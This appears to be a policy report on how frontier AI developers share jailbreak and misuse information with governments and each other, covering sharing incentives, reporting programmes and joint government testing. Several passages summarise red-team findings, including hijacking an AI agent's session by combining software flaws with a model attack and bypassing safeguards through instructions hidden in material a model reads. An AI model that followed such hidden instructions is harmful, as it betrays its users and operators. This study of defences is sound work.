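The argument for earlier referral is that OpenAI had information the police lacked, and some of its staff thought the police should have it. Officers could have combined it with records that OpenAI couldn't see. For example, the game platform Roblox had also banned the shooter, and she had posted about mass shooters elsewhere. Each company saw only part of her behaviour, so each might reasonably have thought that part too weak to report. That is a good reason for a company to set its threshold for referral lower than it would if it assumed it had seen all of a user's relevant behaviour.

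But a warning would not necessarily have prevented the attack, and most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. A classifier that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would flag about 10,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged users would be planning violence. Human review would remove many of the false alarms, but a reviewer sees only the text and may not be able to tell whether a user is planning an attack or writing fiction.

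A false alarm could send armed officers to the home of someone who is ill or was writing fiction. People who fear such a visit may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

Canadian civil-liberties groups have concentrated on the bill's effect on speech. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that platforms trying to avoid fines could suppress lawful expression, and it asked for continuing checks on the risks to privacy (CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026)). The same objection could apply equally to police referrals, because a company that is fined heavily for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one will report too many users. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article republished by a Canadian civil-liberties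 group, also warns that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would shape how chatbot companies behave as intermediaries between users and the police.

Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. But if a company keeps its threshold for reporting secret, he writes, the public can't tell whether its system works. Bill C-34 would partly address this by making companies disclose their criteria. It would be more useful if companies also had to report what came of their referrals, since the number of notifications alone can't show whether a threshold is too high or too low. For companies to do this, the police would have to tell them how many of the warnings were credible.

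### What a company can share without identifying anyone

Much of what a government needs to know about misuse doesn't involve anyone's identity. A developer can describe a jailbreak, name the models it affects and say whether a fix exists. It can send malware signatures and the addresses of fake websites. It can also report how many accounts it banned for each kind of misuse, how it detected them and roughly how long they had been active. This would give officials most of what they need to spot a trend or test a safeguard, but not what they need to stop a particular person.

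Removing a user's name from a conversation doesn't always make them anonymous, because a few messages about a job, an illness and a home town may be enough to identify them. A developer should therefore summarise a conversation or rewrite its prompts before sharing it widely. Defenders need network addresses to block attacks, but an address may lead to a particular household, and European law often treats network addresses as personal data.

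Even statistics can identify someone when the numbers are small. Bill C-34 would ban personal information from the safety plans that companies file, and the published version would have to leave out the circumstances of police notifications. It could still include the number of notifications and the name of each police force, unless publishing them might harm an investigation. In a town of about 2,000 people, such as Tumbler Ridge, neighbours might well work out who a single report to the local police was about.

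## Does sharing threat information work, and why do companies hold back?

A developer can lawfully share a good deal about jailbreaks and misuse without identifying anyone, but it may still prefer not to. Warning others about a jailbreak takes staff time, requires the developer to admit that its safeguards failed, and risks leaking the prompts. Most of the benefit goes to other companies, which can fix their own models before attackers target them.

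### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, each find one jailbreak a month that also works on the other's model. A warning costs the sender *c* and saves the recipient *b*. This example uses invented values of 3 for *c* and 10 for *b*, in any unit of money. The table shows what happens in a single month.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 7, B gains 7 | A loses 3, B gains 10 |
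| A keeps quiet | A gains 10, B loses 3 | Neither gains anything |

A is better off by 3 if it keeps quiet, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither shares, although each would gain 7 if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if the companies expect to deal with each other every month. Suppose each shares until the other refuses once, and then never shares again. Let *w* be the weight a company puts on next month's gains compared with this month's, between 0 and 1. Sharing for good is worth (*b* − *c*)(1 + *w* + *w*² + …), which equals (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A company that refuses gets *b* this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when

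(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With these numbers, *w* has to be at least 0.3. Most companies care about next month nearly as much as this one, so they should easily meet that threshold. A company might fall below it if it expected to leave the market soon, or to get so far ahead of its rivals that their warnings would no longer help it much.

This calculation assumes that each company notices when the other refuses to share, but a developer that withholds a jailbreak usually leaves no trace. Suppose the other company notices a refusal with probability *q*. Withholding then saves *c* today but, with probability *q*, loses *b* − *c* in every later month. Sharing continues if *w* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *q*(*b* − *c*)). If the other company notices only one refusal in ten, the minimum weight *w* rises from 0.3 to about 0.81. This is a good reason for companies in a sharing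 agreement to publish how much each contributes.

An agreement can also reduce *c*. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges between members confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law. A company that had to negotiate such arrangements for every warning would send fewer.

### What the economic literature proves

Economists have studied the same problem in computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, considered two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Each wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss from a breach. When one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other.

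In the paper's simplest case, a dollar of spending that a partner shares protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own. Suppose each firm would spend 10 if it were alone, and each has to share half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.7 and gets the equivalent of 3.3 from its partner, so it has the same protection as it would have alone for a third less money. More generally, the paper proves that both firms are better off if someone can enforce sharing at no cost, though they aren't necessarily more secure. In one example, a firm cuts its own spending so far that its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%, but it saves more than the extra risk costs.

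Gordon and colleagues then removed the enforcement and concluded that if each firm can choose how much to share, both share nothing. Unlike in the game above, sharing has no direct cost in their model. But the more a firm shares, the less its partner spends on its own security, and so the less the firm can learn from its partner. They also proved that even with enforced sharing, the two firms would be better off in total if either spent a little more on security than it chooses to. A frontier developer could similarly test its safeguards less if it expected to hear about jailbreaks from its rivals.

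The firms in this model choose only once, so the result doesn't rule out cooperation that builds up over years. The paper also leaves out competition for customers, which is central to *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005). In that model, two firms choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares information risks a leak that would drive customers away. But customers may trust a firm more when they know its competitor is helping it prevent breaches.

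Firms share some information, but never all of it, if that second effect raises demand, and they share nothing if it lowers demand. They share more when their products are close substitutes, because sharing softens price competition. Larger firms also share more, and a firm that commits to sharing before its rival has decided encourages the rival to follow. Left to themselves, firms share less than would maximise the industry's profits, and the amount that would be best for society is higher still.

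These results depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, Gal-Or and Ghose find that the incentive to share weakens when security costs grow with sales, because sharing then lowers a rival's costs and makes it a tougher competitor. For frontier AI, the incentive depends on how customers react to a serious jailbreak. Every developer has a reason to help the others avoid one if the news makes customers distrust AI models in general, but if customers switch to a competitor instead, a developer may benefit from a rival's jailbreak.

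### When the government receives the report

A report to a government can cost a company much more than a report to a competitor, because a government can ban a model. The report might also become public through a lawsuit or the press. Suppose reporting adds a 5% chance of a loss of 100. The expected cost of a report then rises from 3 to 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 8, and the weight the company must put on the future to keep sharing rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If the added chance is 10%, the expected cost is 13, which is more than the 10 the company could expect in return, so no amount of patience would be enough to sustain sharing.

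The government also has to offer companies something in return for their reports. A competitor can share warnings of its own, but officials would have to offer intelligence about attackers, help with testing or a more predictable path to market. If they offer nothing, the prospect of future exchanges gives a company no reason to report.

The Fable 5 case shows how much a developer can lose. Officials heard about one jailbreak on 11 June 2026, and by the following night Anthropic had switched off two models for everyone. CNAS, the think tank that proposed a standing process for jailbreaks, notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Developers could hardly have planned for this risk before June, but now they have to.

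The case is an imperfect test of whether penalties deter reporting, though, because Amazon's chief executive told the government and the controls fell on Anthropic. (Amazon presumably suffered a little as a large investor.) A developer might still do better to report a jailbreak first, and include its own tests, if a partner, customer or competitor may tell officials anyway. A penalty that follows the discovery of a jailbreak, whoever reports it, discourages companies from looking for jailbreaks more than it discourages them from reporting those that others are likely to find.

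Anthropic's later promise to report more is only weak evidence against deterrence. The company made it while the Commerce Department still controlled its products, and a company free to choose might act differently. A better test would compare how many jailbreaks developers reported voluntarily before and after June.

In Britain, by contrast, UK AISI found jailbreaks in two models, and neither finding led to a ban. According to CNAS, it found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. It also took only hours to find a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed the Fable 5 results in the document it published with the model. UK AISI has no power to take a model off the market, which may be one reason developers are willing to let it look for their models' worst failures.

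### What a safe harbour would change

A safe harbour for developers would stop the government from using a company's timely, good-faith report as grounds to penalise it. In the example above, if this protection cut the added chance of a loss from 10% to 2%, the cost of a report would fall from 13 to 5. Companies could then sustain sharing at a weight of 0.5, whereas before they could not sustain it at any weight.

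But a safe harbour that covered only fines and lawsuits would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the Commerce Department presented its controls as a way to prevent future harm, not as a punishment. No government can promise to leave a dangerous model on sale because its developer was honest, but it could promise a fixed period to repair a model before restricting it, except when the jailbreak is among the most dangerous.

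CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the risk. The mildest response would be to patch the jailbreak. Stronger responses, in increasing order, would be to fix the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users who have verified their identity, and cut off public access. If developers knew in advance the response to each severity rating, they could estimate the consequences of a report and wouldn't have to assume the worst.

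The 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits may not cover many jailbreaks. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the issues companies should consider before joining Gold Eagle, the government's voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run a large voluntary sharing programme, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016. Through this free service, CISA, the cybersecurity agency, passes machine-readable signs of cyberattacks between companies and public bodies. A typical indicator is a malicious network address. Organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share such information before Congress passed the 2015 Act, according to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*.

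The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) reviews the programme every two years. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
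| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The big swings in volume came from single participants. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing in 2022 because of what The Record describes as unspecified security concerns. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the feed open to all participants.

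Most participants only received indicators. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. This is close to what Gordon and colleagues would predict, but free-riding probably isn't the whole explanation. Some participants had trouble with file formats, and others wanted training in how to send information back. CISA had no dedicated staff for the programme in those years, and by 2018 the programme's manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it.

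The indicators were often of limited use. Of 17 participants the inspector general asked, 11 said they lacked the context to decide what to do, and only 5 called the programme effective or helpful. A company that receives a suspicious network address without knowing who used it, or for what, may block it needlessly or ignore it. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, while the number of participants was still growing.

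Other assessments are more positive. A joint report by several inspectors general found that sharing under the 2015 Act had been adequate, although barriers remained, according to Mondaq. The private participants interviewed for the 2025 review said AIS was useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general approached gave any feedback, none of them federal agencies, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, and none of these figures shows how many attacks it prevented, so nobody can say with much confidence whether it is worth the money.

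### Industry sharing centres

Since 1998 the US government has also encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where companies in the same industry warn each other. Sharing was rare at first. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. Many of those companies may not have had a centre to tell, so the survey doesn't show how well the centres worked.

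Companies also had reason to worry about leaks, and a leaked jailbreak could do harm as quickly as a leaked software flaw. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how the security firm NGSS cut ties with CERT, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon, in 2003. NGSS claimed CERT had passed its reports of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. In another case, someone intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

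The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, is the usual example of success. It began in 1999 and now has thousands of member firms. Members can submit reports anonymously and specify how widely others may share them. When attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks used the centre to exchange details of the attacks and ways to withstand them.

Banks have good reasons to cooperate. The same criminals attack many of them, often with the same tools, and a customer who stops trusting online banking may not distinguish between banks. But much of the evidence for FS-ISAC's success comes from the centre and its members. Large banks also spend heavily on their own security, so it is hard to tell how much sharing protects them.

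### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, look for hazards and alert those who can fix them. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

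Pilots who report get limited protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still penalise unprotected violations, but it generally can't use the pilot's own report to do so.

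The number of reports is good evidence that protection and a trusted recipient encourage people to report problems. It is weaker evidence that ASRS made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Analysts also cannot use the reports to measure how common a hazard is, since pilots choose what to report and have an extra reason to report mistakes they might be punished for.

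### Mandatory reports of child abuse

A legal duty to report can stop companies from staying silent, but it can also produce too many reports. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023, most of them from Meta's services.

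These reports have led to arrests and the rescue of children, but researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which reports to investigate first. Many reports lacked basic information, such as whether anyone at the platform had looked at the file. The law punishes platforms that knowingly fail to report, but not those that send unusable reports, so a cautious platform has reason to send too many.

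The total fell to about 20 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun letting platforms combine reports about the same widely shared material. Fewer reports can therefore be an improvement, and a rising total alone does not prove that a government or company has succeeded.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

Pilots kept reporting to ASRS while most AIS participants contributed nothing, and a legal duty can't explain the difference because both programs are voluntary. ASRS offers reporters something valuable in return, and its analysts work out what a report means before they pass on a warning. AIS gave participants much the same feed whether they contributed or not. NCMEC's difficulties suggest that a duty to report doesn't remove the need for such analysts, and may well increase it.

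Jailbreaks are better suited to careful analysis than network addresses. There are far fewer serious jailbreaks, and a single report can include the prompts, the model's answers and the results of tests on other models. Only a handful of companies need the full details, because the developer can usually fix a jailbreak centrally, whereas thousands of organisations may have to block a hacking group's new address.

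Because jailbreaks are easy to fix, developers have less reason to share them. A software vendor usually has to announce a flaw because its customers must install the patch, and its competitors can read the announcement. An AI developer can fix a jailbreak without telling anyone. Its own users are then safer, and it has little to gain from warning other companies, even if the same jailbreak works on their models. United was in much the same position after it warned its own pilots.

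A jailbreak-reporting scheme could copy the separation between NASA and the FAA by sending reports to a body that can't restrict models. The Commerce Department's testing centre lacks that separation, but Congress or the department could forbid the centre from passing on reports for enforcement unless a jailbreak poses an immediate danger.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but an AI developer's report has to name the model for anyone to check the fix, and that name reveals the developer. A warning to other companies could leave out the source, but there are so few frontier developers that the recipients could often guess it.

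### The proposed AI information-sharing centre

The White House recommended an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The centre would share intelligence about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and banking. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

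More than sixteen months later, it is unclear whether the department has set up the centre. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, has taken on part of the centre's intended work. Gold reported at the clearinghouse's launch that AI and cybersecurity companies would use it to coordinate with utilities and banks. But it deals with software flaws, while the proposed centre would deal with threats to AI security more generally.

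It is also unclear how much of a role CISA, the department's own cyber agency, will have. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the new group didn't include CISA, and that experts thought this could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators. By contrast, a report described in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) had called on the government in August to designate AI itself as critical infrastructure and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres.

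That designation could affect who joins an AI-ISAC. The White House described a centre that would mainly serve industries that use AI. A bank or power company can't fix a jailbreak in someone else's model, so it can only restrict its own use until the developer fixes it. To help fix jailbreaks, the centre would need frontier developers as members, including those outside the FMF.

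## What does joint research between developers and governments consist of?

In joint research, a developer and a government look for problems that neither has found yet, whereas a developer that reports a jailbreak shares something it already knows. The government brings expertise in weapons, intelligence and security, while the developer supplies the models and often much of the equipment. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the US government dedicated teams, expertise and computing time for this work, but did not specify a sum of money.

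### What a developer can contribute

The table lists the main forms of support and compares them with the wording of Anthropic's promises.

| Form of support | What it lets a government do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Hire its own staff and buy its own equipment | Nothing |
| Staff | Understand an unfamiliar system quickly and get test problems fixed | Technical staff beside the evaluators during testing; teams for shared priorities |
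| Computing time | Run more tests, and longer ones | A "significant" allocation of unstated size |
| Models without safeguards | Measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide | Early access to models, with no mention of versions without safeguards |
| The safeguards themselves | Look for jailbreaks and work out which protection failed | Early access, and access to new safeguards built after a jailbreak |
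| Tools | Repeat a test on other companies' models, or detect misuse | Evaluations and tooling that the government can use across the industry |

To measure what a model knows about weapons, evaluators need a version without safeguards, because a model trained to refuse such questions will do badly on the test however much it knows. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators need them switched on, and they can work faster if they can see which classifier blocked a request. Anthropic may have taken access to models without safeguards for granted. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the Commerce Department's testing centre models with reduced or no safeguards.

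The centre needs the other kinds of help too. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in May 2026 that the centre lacked the staff and computing power of big technology companies (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). "Compute allocation" could mean free use of Claude, or it could mean processors on which officials can run any model they like. Free use of Claude would help the centre test Anthropic's models, but it wouldn't help much with a Chinese model whose files anyone can download. Money would be more flexible than either, since the centre could spend it on testing a rival's model or on staff with no obligation to Anthropic.

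Joint research can produce tools that remain useful long after a project ends. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects attempts to use Claude for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* that it already runs the classifier on Claude traffic and that early data suggest it works well on real conversations. It also planned to share the approach with the FMF, the industry body, so that other developers could build their own versions with the NNSA.

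### The agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre

The centre began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

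The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But CAISI continued to test frontier models for abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

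On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for other research as well as testing before and after release, and allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

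The existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI changed at about the same time. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The department had renegotiated them to follow Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. Five large developers therefore had testing agreements with CAISI before the dispute over Fable 5 and the voluntary testing framework of August 2026.

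Microsoft plans to develop shared test data and procedures with CAISI for adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a system fail. The aim is to let other researchers repeat the tests. With UK AISI, Microsoft will study how to measure high-risk abilities and whether safeguards against them work, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). The British programme also includes research on how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations, which goes well beyond testing a model before launch. Microsoft gives no budget or timetable.

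An MOU normally records what each side intends to do without creating duties a court would enforce, so a developer could probably stop providing models without breaking a contract. The legal form of the three newer agreements is less clear, because NIST calls them only "agreements".

### The rules for cooperative research agreements

US law also allows a more formal arrangement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner combine resources for a specified project. In March 2026, CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with confidential data (NIST, *Announcement*, 2026). The two organizations are studying how to test an AI system when the model, the test questions or the data must stay secret.

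Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and services but can't pay its partner, according to the statute reproduced in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The partner may contribute all of these as well as money, which the laboratory can use to hire people for the project without counting them against its normal staffing limits. A developer could therefore pay the salaries of the officials who test its models. The statute requires agencies to make sure their conduct rules address conflicts of interest, but it doesn't forbid this arrangement.

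The partner also gets rights over the results. If its own employees make an invention, it can keep the patent and normally gives the government a free licence. If a government employee helps make the invention, the government must give the partner the option of an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. These rules suit safety research less well than they suit a company that wants to turn laboratory research into a product. If a government scientist and Anthropic's engineers invented a better safety classifier under a CRADA, Anthropic could choose an exclusive licence and keep the classifier from its competitors, though the government could override the licence in exceptional cases to meet health or safety needs. A good agreement would settle before the work began whether Anthropic would take the option or decline it.

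The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information from its partner. It may also withhold new results for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. The design of a safeguard might well qualify. An embarrassing test score is harder to classify as a trade secret, but the statute doesn't require the laboratory to publish it.

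It is unclear whether these rules apply to developers' MOUs. The statute defines a CRADA by what the parties agree to do, so an agreement called an MOU may still be subject to the rules. US agencies also generally need legal authority to accept contributions from private companies, and a CRADA provides it. If Anthropic's computing time is a donation to government research rather than free access during a test, the two sides may need a more formal agreement than an MOU.

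### What joint testing has found

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's researchers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but when they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, they succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

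CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were unusable. OpenAI's own post is probably the better guide, since it attributes this mistake to CAISI while praising the centre's work. Whoever made the mistake, the finding is good evidence for joint research, because the attack depended on both conventional software flaws and a weakness in the model, and a team that understood only one of these could easily have missed it.

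UK AISI examined OpenAI's safeguards in more depth. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks of the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave UK AISI's researchers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans and, at times, individual safeguards, so that the researchers could keep working and test each part separately. The two teams met about once a week. When UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI repaired it and UK AISI tested the system again.

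OpenAI's work with UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

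An attacker has none of the access that UK AISI had, so a jailbreak it found with that access may be much harder to find from outside. For the same reason, a failed search by well-informed researchers is better evidence of safety than a failed search by outsiders. OpenAI didn't publish success rates from before and after the work, and it was also running thousands of hours of other safety tests, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from UK AISI. UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which showed that the improvement didn't protect every later model against every kind of misuse.

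Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how early consultations with the two governments grew into continuing access at several stages of a model's development. Government researchers tested Claude and the classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks. CyberScoop reports that they found ways to get past the protections by hiding instructions in the material Claude reads, and that they also found a universal jailbreak that standard detection tools missed. Anthropic judged the jailbreak serious enough to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness.

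These accounts come mostly from the companies, which have an incentive to describe the flaws they fixed quickly and leave out those they didn't. CAISI confirmed in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that its research had led to concrete security improvements, but it gave no figures of its own.

Less public information is available about the American work in 2026. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April, and NIST published a summary, but DeepSeek had no testing agreement with CAISI that publication could have put at risk. The public learned from Anthropic that CAISI viewed Fable 5's safeguards favourably and that UK AISI's results were less flattering. Anthropic deserves some credit for releasing UK AISI's results, but in both cases the company being tested controlled the announcement.

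### Dependence on the companies

Government evaluators who use a company's computers and staff can lose their independence even if nobody acts in bad faith. The company may be able to see the test questions and train its next model to do well on them. Its engineers know the system best, so evaluators will tend to look where the engineers suggest. And if the company can reduce its help after a bad result, evaluators have a reason to phrase their findings gently.

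Some of the problems with relying on developers for models and computing time are fairly easy to prevent. OpenMined's methods could let CAISSI, as the centre has been called since the autumn, run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. A developer could commit computing time several years in advance, so that it couldn't withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. Several developers could pay into a common pool, which would make the centre less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic's promise neither includes nor rules out such terms.

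The centre's small budget makes it hard to refuse help. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI receives $10 million a year. If each employee costs $250,000 with overheads, an invented but plausible figure, the budget covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing time. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Public funding would arguably protect the centre's independence better than an equal donation from OpenAI, because Congress would control the money and OpenAI couldn't take it back.

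Companies can also hire private firms to test their models, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted this. But a company can limit what private evaluators see or stop hiring them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that the growth of such testing makes the government's own role unclear. One answer is that government evaluators can use classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, and don't depend on developers for business.

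### Dependence on the administration

CAISI also depends on an administration that has repeatedly changed the centre's director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, took the post in April 2026 and lost it after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, although he had given up equity in the company to take the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. As of May, the centre had no permanent basis in law. Lawmakers had introduced bills to give it one, but none had passed.

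The centre has also reportedly stopped publishing research that would let outsiders judge its work. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. It appeared on 10 June, two days before Commerce restricted Fable 5. If it is accurate, CAISI couldn't have published its own assessment during the dispute, when a neutral account would have been most useful. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI still publishes guidance, including October's practices for handling incidents, but this doesn't show how particular models performed.

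There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help attackers choose a model, and a developer may not share details of its safeguards with CAISI if it expects the press to report them. These reasons justify removing details or delaying publication until a fix is ready, but they don't justify withholding which models CAISI has tested or whether their developers fixed the problems it found.

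In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also objects that treating model safety as a national security issue encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

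Others argue that working closely with the White House could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. The events of June lend this argument some support, since technical staff with regular access to the president's advisers might have explained what the Fable 5 jailbreak could and couldn't do before anyone set a deadline. Staff could give such advice without giving the White House any control over their conclusions. It would help if the centre recorded each finding before sending it to the White House, so that Congress or an inspector general could later check whether anyone had changed it.

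### UK AISI's budget and access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its work with developers aims to help governments understand AI's risks and help companies strengthen their systems. Associated Press puts the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. With that much public money, an evaluator can hire its own specialists and run long projects, such as the one with OpenAI, without relying on gifts.

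UK AISI isn't fully independent either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its priorities. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were also among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research grant fund that UK AISI launched in 2025. Funding outside researchers creates less of a conflict of interest than paying for tests of the donor's own models, but UK AISI does test Anthropic's models.

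A larger budget doesn't guarantee access either. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic launched its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. Only selected US organisations could use the model at the time, so the decision may reflect limits on who could receive it more than a loss of interest in testing. UK AISI could still find flaws later, but it had missed the chance to find them before anyone used the model, when Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards.

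## What would a common security bar contain, and who would set it?

A common security bar is a minimum level of security, safeguards and testing that every frontier developer would meet. No agreed industry standard required Anthropic to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, and the last of the company's June promises was to help create such a standard.

Attackers can switch models, so one developer's strong safeguards protect the public only if its rivals' safeguards are strong too. Security costs money and slows a company down. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post from before the Mythos models, argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt the strictest protection on its own, partly because less careful companies are setting the pace. A bar that applied to every developer would weaken that argument.

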